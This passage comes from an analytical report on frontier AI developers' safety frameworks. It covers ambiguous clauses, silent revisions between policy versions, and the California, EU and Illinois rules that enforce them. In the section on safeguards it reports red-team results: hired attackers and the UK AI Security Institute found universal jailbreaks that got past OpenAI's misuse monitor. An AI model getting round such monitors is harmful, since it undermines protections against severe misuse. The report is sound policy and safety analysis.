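Google's reading makes sense for a small trial, but less sense as access widens. A company may learn things from a few hundred testers that belong in the final report, and it might have to rewrite a report published too early. But the risk that the commitments address depends on who can use the model and what it can do, whereas Google's "experimental" label described how finished the product was. A person who wants to misuse a model can do so with or without that label, and by the end of March Google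 had put no real limit on who could use the model.

The Seoul text also treats assessing risks and reporting them to the public as separate duties, which people sometimes conflated in the public argument. Google could have assessed the risks before the release, as it said it had, and still have reported them late. An experimental label is a better excuse for a late report than for a missing assessment, because the report may change as the product does.

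### When safeguards are good enough

When a safeguard requirement clearly applies, the remaining question is what satisfies it. OpenAI accepted that GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and its framework required those safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The test results OpenAI published show how hard this standard is to apply.

One safeguard was an automated monitor that reads users' requests and the model's answers and blocks dangerous ones. OpenAI hired people to attack it. They spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work across many forbidden requests, and submitted 21. Six worked on all six test requests, and another 14 worked on at least four. In a separate campaign, attackers found 132 confirmed cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK's AI Security Institute, a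 government body, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each.

OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks from its own campaign were "not blocking", meaning they did not need to delay the release. It reasoned that new jailbreaks would be hard to find, that monitoring and account bans could still catch people who used one, and that it could fix known ones quickly. The Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient. This judgment may have been sound, because a jailbreak that works once does not give an attacker weeks of undisturbed access, and the severe harms in OpenAI's analysis mostly involve long attack campaigns. But someone who read "sufficiently" more strictly could use the same numbers to argue that the monitor was not ready.

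The framework could narrow this disagreement because OpenAI is supposed to identify, for each safeguard, a way of measuring how well it works and "an efficacy threshold". The system card gives one such threshold. The first stage of the monitor, which picks out conversations about cybersecurity, had to catch at least 90% of them. OpenAI has not published a maximum number of universal jailbreaks or a minimum number of hours it should take to find one. It may have set these thresholds in its internal Safeguards Report, since it kept some details of that report private because they could help attackers. Outsiders can see that OpenAI accepted six jailbreaks, but they can't tell whether six was below a limit chosen in advance.

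*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had made a more general criticism of this wording in 2025. Sufficiently minimising a risk sounds like the right goal for any dangerous capability at any level, so the phrase doesn't specify how strong safeguards for the High level should be.

### Anthropic's security standard and the cloud companies

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was more specific because it listed the attackers it was supposed to stop. ASL-3 was a level of protection in earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic first applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard required the company to be "highly protected" against "most attackers" who might try to steal its model weights, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate espionage teams. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or a few other groups with similar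 resources. Shortly before activating the standard, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders in version 2.2 of the policy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued on the site in late 2025 that Anthropic was probably not meeting this standard. Anthropic keeps its weights on computers owned by cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which also compete with it in AI. Because these companies control the buildings and the hardware, a corporate espionage team inside one of them would start with access that no ordinary thief has. Habryka reasoned that Anthropic's promise to be protected against corporate espionage teams covered such a team too, and that Anthropic was unlikely to be protected against it.

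Anthropic said publicly that it had implemented the standard, and the text allows several arguments for this position. Someone at a cloud company with access to the machines holding the weights closely resembles a sophisticated insider, even though Anthropic does not employ them. A promise about "most attackers" might also permit a few exceptions within the listed groups, so a company could be highly protected against corporate espionage in general while remaining exposed to two or three unusually well-placed firms.

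The insider argument is better than the argument from "most". If "most" allowed Anthropic to leave out whichever listed attackers were hardest to stop, there would be little reason to list them. The exclusion of insiders comes from the text, but it was written with people inside a company in mind, and the two sides disagree about whether it extends to suppliers. Habryka's reading is also awkward, because it would mean that no developer that rents computers from a rival could easily meet the standard, and Anthropic probably did not intend to promise something it could only achieve by building its own data centres.

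Part of the dispute is factual, so better drafting could not settle it. Even if everyone agreed that the requirement covered espionage by a cloud company, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic encrypts its weights, who holds the keys, and what a data centre technician could copy to judge whether Anthropic complies. Companies have good reasons not to publish these details.

### Who settled the wording, and when

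In all four disputes, only the developer's interpretation had any immediate effect. Outsiders learned of that interpretation in different ways and at different times.

| Dispute | Where the developer's reading appeared | When |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | In a note in the system card | With the release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Nowhere directly; readers inferred it from the system card and risk discussion | Six weeks after internal deployment |
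| Gemini 2.5 Pro | In an executive's remarks to a reporter | About a week after the release |
| ASL-3 security | In the policy's list of attackers, which did not settle the status of cloud companies | Before the standard took effect |

OpenAI deserves some credit for being the only company to say openly that its wording had two readings and which one it was using. But it did so in the document that announced the release, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI had understood the clause this way since April 2025 or had settled on this reading when it found that its monitoring would not satisfy the other one.

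Written records could distinguish between these possibilities. OpenAI's framework commits it to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so there should be a record of how the group dealt with misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. If a memo from before the test results already describes autonomy as a condition, the company's account of what it meant becomes much more believable. For Mythos, the equivalent would be a dated finding that the model was or was not in scope. Version 3.0 attached a consequence only to a finding that a model was in scope, so Anthropic had no comparable deadline for recording a finding that it was not.

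## How developers change vague wording between versions

A developer can also settle the meaning of an ambiguous clause by rewriting it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found that its staff had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy. On one reading, the policy had to be amended first. Anthropic disclosed the problem and removed the ambiguity in the new version of the policy. This seems reasonable, since the company believed the new tasks made a better test. But a developer can also rewrite a clause when much more depends on its meaning, and the developer chooses both the new wording and when it takes effect.

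Revisions also change the standard a reviewer applies. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations". A reviewer who had only the 2025 text would find no breach on this point and might not know about the earlier promise.

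The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, because the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure restrains the company, but readers can't learn from it what changed.

### Redlines, changelogs and announcements

For *Silent Revision*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. The collection has 43 framework files and nine related documents, with nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu sorted the developers' accounts of these revisions into four forms.

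| Form | What the reader gets | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Redline | The full text with every insertion and deletion marked | 5, all by Anthropic |
| Itemised changelog | A list of individual changes | 6 |
| Narrative account | A description in prose, usually a blog post | 4 |
| None | Only the new text | 4, all by xAI |

Developers also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in early 2025 Meta deleted "match or" from its description of the models its framework covered, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the best existing ones. Both copies are labelled "version 1.1", so readers with different copies could disagree about whether the framework covers a given model.

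### The silent revision rate

Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve of the fourteen pairs that had no redline. Each commitment in the earlier version was retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document, and the later version could also add new ones. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, how much the developer discloses, or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. A change that strengthens a commitment in one way and weakens it in another counts as a weakening.

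The next question is whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change, the change is partially announced. If the account does not even identify the group, the change is silent. For *M* material changes, of which *P* are partially announced and *S* are silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

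- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Google DeepMind made 32 material changes to its safety framework when it moved from version 2.0 to 3.0 in September 2025. The company fully announced 8 of them, partially announced 11 and did not announce 13. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 24/32 = 75%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the changes not announced at all, is 13/32 = 41%. Seventeen of the changes weakened the framework, and the company fully announced none of these. It fully announced three of the seven changes that strengthened the framework and five of the eight additions.

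In one of the seventeen weakenings, the threshold for accelerating AI research lost its example of a doubling ("e.g. 2x"). Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, so Zhu counts the change as partially announced. Two smaller edits to the same sentence may matter as much. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. The baseline also changed from "2020-2024 rates" to "historical rates", which could include more recent and faster years. Suppose progress on some index averaged 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, rose to 15 in 2025, and then reached 20 with a new model's help. That is a doubling under the old text. Under the new text, the company could compare 20 with 15 and argue that an increase of a third is not substantial.

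### Weakened commitments and new ones

For the eight pairs that came with a changelog or announcement, Zhu found that 252 of 392 material changes (64%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) were silent on the strict measure and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. The difference consists of partially announced changes, which only the strict measure counts as silent. For example, Microsoft changed how often it reviews its framework, from discussing improvements every six months to at least every twelve, and its changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

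The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. If a whole section counts as announced whenever the developer announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49%.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. If we counted all of those as strengthenings, the share would fall to about 48% of all material changes. Whether a framework became weaker overall therefore depends on how much the new commitments are worth.

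Weakenings were also harder to spot, with 70% of them silent on the strict measure, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that developers usually mentioned the area they had changed but often did not say that they had loosened it. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about what they have added.

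The strict rate was 70% for narrative accounts and 61% for itemised ones, but with only eight pairs, the difference could be due to chance. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit less, while longer accounts omitted only slightly less than shorter ones.

### How far the coding can be trusted

Deciding whether a developer "announced" a change requires judgment, so Zhu tested whether other coders would make the same decisions. Zhu measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is how often the coders disagreed and D_e is how often they would disagree if they assigned the same mix of labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

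Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In one check, new coders looked at 249 disputed cases and agreed with the existing decisions on whether they were material 93% of the time. But about 93% of the cases were material, so coders labelling at random in that proportion would disagree only 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 13% of the time. With 7% actual disagreement, alpha is roughly 1 − 0.07/0.13 = 0.46, close to the 0.43 that Zhu reports.

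In a separate sample of fifty cases, two further coders reached alphas of 0.94 and 1.00 on whether changes were material, and 0.92 on the kind of change. On whether the developer had announced the changes, the alphas were only 0.59 and 0.60, below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced, and the strict rate depends on that distinction. These coders' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% for the same cases in the main coding. The lenient rate is less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

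A more basic limitation is that all these additional coders were language models, which may agree because they make the same mistake. They were also all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, although the results do not favor Anthropic. The only human coder was the author, who also wrote the rules, had a hypothesis about the result and made the final decision on disputed cases. It seems fairly safe to conclude that developers leave many changes unannounced, but not to rely on the exact percentages.

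### Version 2.2 and the insider footnote

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers theft of model weights by the company's own employees, among others. Before May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) extended the exclusion to anyone who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. The standard therefore no longer covered an engineer who could request access, although that engineer is better placed to steal the weights than someone it still covered, such as an accountant with no route to those systems.

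Anthropic called this "a minor revision". Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. The size of the change depends on how many employees could request access to systems that process weights, and on what counts as such a system. The policy specifies neither. If most technical staff could request access, the exclusion was large. The exclusion could also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminal hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account.

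The timing made critics suspect that Anthropic could not meet the old standard. That is possible, but the company might also have met it temporarily with measures too burdensome to keep. A later account by Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time that January to work on the policy, points to another explanation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he speaks for himself and not the company, he recalls confusion about what the standard was meant to achieve. Some people believed it required stopping even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it required less.

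If Karnofsky is right, the company used the footnote to settle a real internal disagreement, but chose the easier reading just before the standard took effect. Everyone could see the new wording in the redline, but to tell whether it clarified the standard or lowered it, a reviewer would also need to know what the security team had been working towards in the months before.

### Version 3.0 and the pause commitment

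Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in stages.

| Version | What Anthropic promised to do without the required safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause scaling, delay deployment, or both |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Reduce interim risk to acceptable levels; if interim measures fell short, withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of comparable models until security was ready |
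| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay as needed while it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up |

Anthropic first loosened the wording in version 2.0, in October 2024, when it replaced "pause" with "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 3.0 received far more attention.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) already let the company loosen its restrictions in some cases, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. At first it could do so only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version also allowed it when competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. They explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had weaker ones. Under the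 third version, it starts from a lower level of protection and adds more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not show that the risks were either low or high, so its thresholds had not persuaded others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might not be able to meet the requirements at the higher safety levels. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He thought ASL-4 would have required protection against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no plausible way to achieve this without something close to a pause, possibly lasting years. He thought such a pause would be a mistake because others would carry on.

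Karnofsky also writes that Anthropic's risk assessments felt subject to "distortive pressures". In Williams and Freund's summary of the problem, a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if it must then pause or face other heavy consequences. A strict consequence can therefore lead a developer to read a vague threshold more narrowly, and removing the consequence might make the reading more honest.

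Karnofsky believes the strict requirements in Anthropic's old policy made its models harder to jailbreak, because they gave many busy teams a shared goal. But he now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he expected, and he wants people to judge each revision on its merits instead of presuming that loosening a policy is dishonourable. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

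Critics object that a company should not be able to remove a constraint just as it starts to restrict the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes, "Precise language becomes vague language, throughout." He argues that the old levels were valuable to outsiders because Anthropic had to either keep its promises, even at great expense, or admit that it had not. The new policy relies on "strong arguments" that the risk is contained, and Anthropic decides whether its own arguments are strong.

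This criticism is persuasive about the loss of precision. Under version 2.2, training a more capable model without ASL-3 security would have been a recognisable breach. It is much harder to show that a weak argument is one. But precision was of limited use if the company was never going to pause. Williams and Freund doubted that it would, and after a negative first reaction they came to see the change more positively. They prefer an openly weaker promise to one that Anthropic would not keep, and they value the new Risk Reports, but they worry that other developers will copy the loosening without the reports.

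Version 3.0 also dropped the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work and kept only the more demanding one for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached the lower threshold, and after the change it no longer had to determine whether they had. The rewrite had been in preparation too long to be a response to Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

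Anthropic did not publish a redline for this revision, its largest. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 58 were silent on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened the pause commitment, but never mentioned that it had dropped its promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The only item on that list was cyber operations, so dropping it also ended Anthropic's promise to test models for cyberattack capabilities. Even changes that count as announced can be hard to find. The change to the promise to delete model weights counts as announced because Anthropic explained that it was replacing its strictest unilateral commitments as a group, but its announcement never mentions deleting weights.

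### A duty to list each change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Californian and European rules already require some explanation of revisions, but a developer can explain why it rewrote a policy without identifying the commitments it changed.

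When Anthropic updated its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, it described two minor clarifications and some "smaller edits for style and clarity" on its website. Zhu traced this redlined revision separately and found five material changes, four of which weakened the framework. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's prose accounts described only three properly. They omitted a change to the test for when an internal model needs its own risk analysis, one of the clauses at issue in the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview.

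A redline probably would not satisfy the duty automatically, although Zhu argues that it would. It marks changed words but doesn't show which changes matter or whether they loosen the commitment, and a reader may miss a deleted "can" among dozens of corrections. With a list, the developer decides what is material and can leave out a change it considers minor. Publishing both would let readers check the list against the redline.

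A reviewer also needs the earlier versions of a framework, because a fair compliance review uses the version in force when the developer made its decision. Those versions are not always available. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three by the time Zhu collected the documents, so nobody could check the changelog against them.

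## What the law demands when a framework is vague

For most of the history of safety frameworks, a developer that broke its own framework risked bad publicity but no specific legal penalty. California changed this with SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

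Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from internal use.

The law does not specify where a threshold should lie or how well a safeguard must work. In its July 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. The version the committee analysed required developers to describe their plans "in specific detail", but the final list of topics omits those words.

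| Duty under SB 53 | What the developer must do | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Follow its own framework | Whose reading of an unclear clause counts |
| Honesty | Make no materially false or misleading statement about its compliance | How unclear a clause must be before a mistaken statement about it is reasonable |
| Explaining changes | Publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Which modifications are material |
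| Reporting on new models | Publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it deploys the model | How much of its reasoning to include |

A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. The law does not specify how to count violations. If a company runs a model for ten weeks without a safeguard that its framework requires, that could be one violation or many.

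SB 53 binds a developer to the current text of its framework, but the developer can change that text at any time. The 30-day rule lets it loosen a clause first and explain the change afterwards.

### Whose reading counts

Anyone judging whether a developer complied must first know which document the duty covers. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its older Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework as well as its older Preparedness Framework. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the older policies seem to fit that description too. A company could still argue that only the document it wrote for the law is binding.

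If a clause in a company's framework has two readings, a court could ask what the company meant by it or what a reasonable reader would take it to mean. SB 53 requires courts to construe the Act itself "liberally", but it has no rule for construing a company's framework.

The second approach fits the law better. SB 53 makes companies publish their frameworks so that the public can know how they manage risk, and publication would achieve little if a company's private intention could override the published words. In contract law, a court that cannot otherwise settle an ambiguity reads it against the party that drafted the text. It seems fair to apply the same rule to a developer that wrote its framework alone and could have made it clearer.

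Courts are reluctant to punish people for breaking a rule they could not have understood. A developer could object on this ground because it faces a penalty, not a contract claim. The objection is good when a legislature wrote the rule, but weaker when the developer wrote it.

None of this helps much when a word is merely vague. If OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the safeguards were plainly insufficient. A company with some test results and a written rationale would have a decent defence. Optional clauses can't be legally enforced at all.

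The honesty rule has an exception for statements that were both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". The exception covers only statements. Suppose a company honestly and reasonably misreads its framework, leaves out a required safeguard, and announces that it has complied. The company has a defence for the announcement, but the law's text contains no matching defence for leaving out the safeguard.

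For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI disclosed that the relevant clause of its framework was ambiguous and said which reading it used, so it is hard to argue that the company misled anyone about its compliance. But whether it complied still depends on which reading is right.

SB 53 defines "deploy", a word that frameworks often leave undefined, as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under this definition, Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro would not by itself have postponed a report, had the law been in force in 2025. The definition also matters for Claude Mythos Preview, which some partner companies used for weeks before Anthropic published the model's system card. Anthropic had arguably already deployed the model, and its report was due then, if the partners were mainly using it for their own security work, but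 not if they were mainly evaluating it. The law does not change what "public deployment" means in Anthropic's own policy, so a report can be on time under the law and late under the policy, or the reverse.

### California's action against OpenAI

The attorney general does not appear to have acted publicly on the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. His office instead announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August over the July attack on Hugging Face, and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

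California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

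Claims like these let the state avoid much of the argument about the framework's wording. To show that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, the state does not have to establish whether one column of a table in the Preparedness Framework sets a condition for another. The drawback is that a court could decide the whole case without ruling on how to read a vague framework.

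### Measurable tiers in the European Union

European rules rely less on the developer's own wording. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that have not signed.

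A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must define risk tiers for the main severe risks. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the company's model has not yet reached. The company must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and why that method is sound, and it must allow a margin for error. It should go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

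By this standard, "meaningful uplift" looks inadequate on its own, because no test can measure whether uplift is meaningful. A tier defined as doubling the rate at which novices complete a specified laboratory task would qualify. But the Code doesn't set the size of the increase. A company could choose a tenfold increase, which is just as measurable but much less protective, and would have to defend that choice in its justification.

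Signatories must also assess their own frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think something has gone badly wrong. The assessment covers adherence, including every departure from the framework and the reasons for it, and adequacy, meaning whether the framework is appropriate for the risks. These two parts resemble a compliance review and an adequacy review, except that the company carries them out itself.

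The company must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming the framework or an update to it. Each update needs a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Neither SB 53 nor the Code explicitly requires the kind of list that Zhu proposed.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times the Californian penalty for one violation.

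This gives European frameworks an outside body, the AI Office, with the authority to disagree with a developer about what an open standard requires. Voluntary frameworks have no such body. The AI Office's role resembles that of the administrative body in Hart's "safe systems of work" example. It could tell a developer that its reading of "acceptable" is too generous before an accident happens, whereas a Californian court would normally consider the question only after the attorney general had sued.

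### Audits of compliance

In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to require annual outside audits of whether developers follow their own protocols. The audits were to start in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. By September the bill no longer included this requirement. The committee attributed this and several other changes to opponents' concerns.

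The same committee had called audits arguably the most significant difference between SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which was then awaiting the governor's decision. But New York's final law, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require them. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

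The Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law's section on frameworks. That section takes most of its wording from California's law, including the duty to "comply with" the developer's own framework. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor's report must describe the developer's compliance or lack of it. Latham & Watkins describes the test as whether the developer has "substantially complied".

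The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, has more detail. The auditor must describe any "material deviations", explain them and their rationale, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over the framework. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, as in California, but it rises to $3 million for later ones.

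"Substantially complied" adds a second vague standard to the framework's own vague wording. A developer could keep 39 of its 40 commitments, or 97.5%, and still break the most important one, its promise to halt development. The duty to report material deviations should reveal the broken promise, but if the promise is ambiguous and the auditor accepts the developer's reading of it, there may be no deviation to report.

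Two other Californian bills from 2025 dealt with who would do the checking. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. SB 813, in its early form, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and would have given developers some legal protection if their models passed. The certifying bodies, as well as the developers, would then have had a say in which safeguards were adequate.

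### Reporting that a clause is too unclear to judge

Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would require an annual audit that covers vague wording. The auditor would have to report any instance in which the developer's protocol was "not stated clearly enough to determine if the large developer has complied". The auditor would also have to report whether the developer complied with its protocol and whether it broke the bill's rules on honesty and redaction.

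The audit requirement dropped from SB 53 would similarly have had the auditor check whether the developer's policy was clear enough to judge compliance. The final version of SB 53 has no such rule, and neither does the Senate's text of the Illinois law. An Illinois auditor could still point out an unclear policy when recommending improvements, but that text doesn't require it. The Michigan bill seems unlikely to pass. LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) showed it still in a House committee in March 2026, nine months after its introduction and after its duties were supposed to begin.

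The clause would change what an auditor reports. Suppose a framework has 40 commitments, and an auditor finds that the developer kept 25, broke 3, and worded the other 12 too vaguely for anyone to tell whether it kept them.

| Way of reporting | Result |
|---|---|
| Count only clear breaches against the developer | 37 of 40 kept (93%) |
| Separate out the unclear clauses | 25 of 28 kept (89%), with 12 that nobody can judge |

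Under the first method, a developer can improve its score by making its commitments vaguer. If it rewrote the three broken commitments so that nobody could judge them either, it would score 100%. Under the second method, its result would be 25 of 25, with a list of 15 unclear clauses that readers could compare with last year's 12.

The auditor would still need a test for when wording is too unclear. A strict auditor could put most of a framework on the list, since almost any word has borderline cases. The bill's phrase suggests a practical test, which is whether the auditor can determine compliance in the case at hand. If the framework's word is "sufficiently", the auditor can tell that a developer with no safeguards hasn't complied, but may be unable to judge one whose filters failed in three attempts out of a thousand.

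Unclear wording would not in itself violate the bill, so the main consequence for the developer would be embarrassment. But it could be evidence of a violation, because the bill requires developers to describe their protocols "in detail", including the thresholds at which risks become intolerable and what the developer will do when a model passes one. If an auditor repeatedly found that nobody could judge compliance with these clauses, the attorney general would have a reason to ask whether the developer had met that requirement.

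### Deception law and voluntary promises

Laws against deceiving consumers can apply to a framework even where no AI statute does. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used its authority over deceptive business practices against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Like a privacy policy, a safety framework is a document that a company chose to publish about its own conduct.

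The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. When a developer's claim has more than one reasonable meaning, the developer is responsible for any false one, even if another is true. This rule is much stricter than anything in the text of SB 53, under which the same ambiguity could support a good-faith defence.

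Vague claims are harder to challenge legally than ambiguous ones. Regulators and courts usually treat a general boast, such as "we take safety seriously", as sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards is more definite but still hard to prove false. It may also be hard to show that a clause on a topic such as internal deployment affects anyone's decision to buy a subscription, and the people most at risk from a dangerous model may never have been customers.

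States have their own versions of these laws. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer-protection statutes. California sued the company in November, and the Florida Attorney General's Office has also sued it under Florida's deceptive-practices act. These cases could establish how far a company's safety statements bind it, even if its framework gives it discretion.

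### Whether binding frameworks reward vaguer drafting

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking promises that it wrote itself. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, described this arrangement approvingly in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), saying that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and "then they will have to follow them". A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less in the next draft of its framework.

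Suppose a developer is choosing between two clauses to describe the same safeguards. One promises that hired attackers will need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and the other promises "robust" protection against jailbreaks. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the attackers will find one sooner. That would be a provable breach of the precise clause, so the expected penalty is up to $200,000 (20% of $1 million). Under the vague clause, the attorney general might win one such case in ten, which would reduce the expected penalty to at most $20,000.

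A difference of $180,000 is trivial to a company with billions in revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to shape how it drafts its framework. An official finding that it broke its own safety rules would probably cost it much more, through lost customers and other lawsuits. Some proposals would also give developers more to gain from adhering to their frameworks. SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and adhered to it. Because vague commitments are the easiest to adhere to, a developer that made them could more easily gain a defence against claims that could run to billions.

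There is little evidence that this has already happened. Before California enacted SB 53, xAI had loosened several commitments and Karnofsky was pushing Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. Zhu's figures on weakened commitments do not isolate the law's effect. A better test would compare how often developers loosened commitments before and after January 2026, and check whether companies below the revenue threshold did so less often.

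The usual reply is that a law can set minimum content, so that a developer cannot protect itself by publishing very little. The ten topics that SB 53 requires frameworks to cover prevent some evasion. For example, Stelling and colleagues found frameworks that never mentioned internal audit, and a company that ignored internal governance entirely would now be breaking the law.

But a law can require developers to address a topic without requiring a definite commitment on it. A developer could write that it "assesses capability thresholds through holistic expert judgment and applies mitigations proportionate to the risk". That sentence arguably describes an approach to two of the ten topics, and almost no conduct would breach it. The attorney general could reply that a company that names no thresholds has not described how it defines them, and the instruction to construe the Act liberally would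 support that argument. Still, a court would have to stretch the meaning of "approaches" quite far to require numbers.

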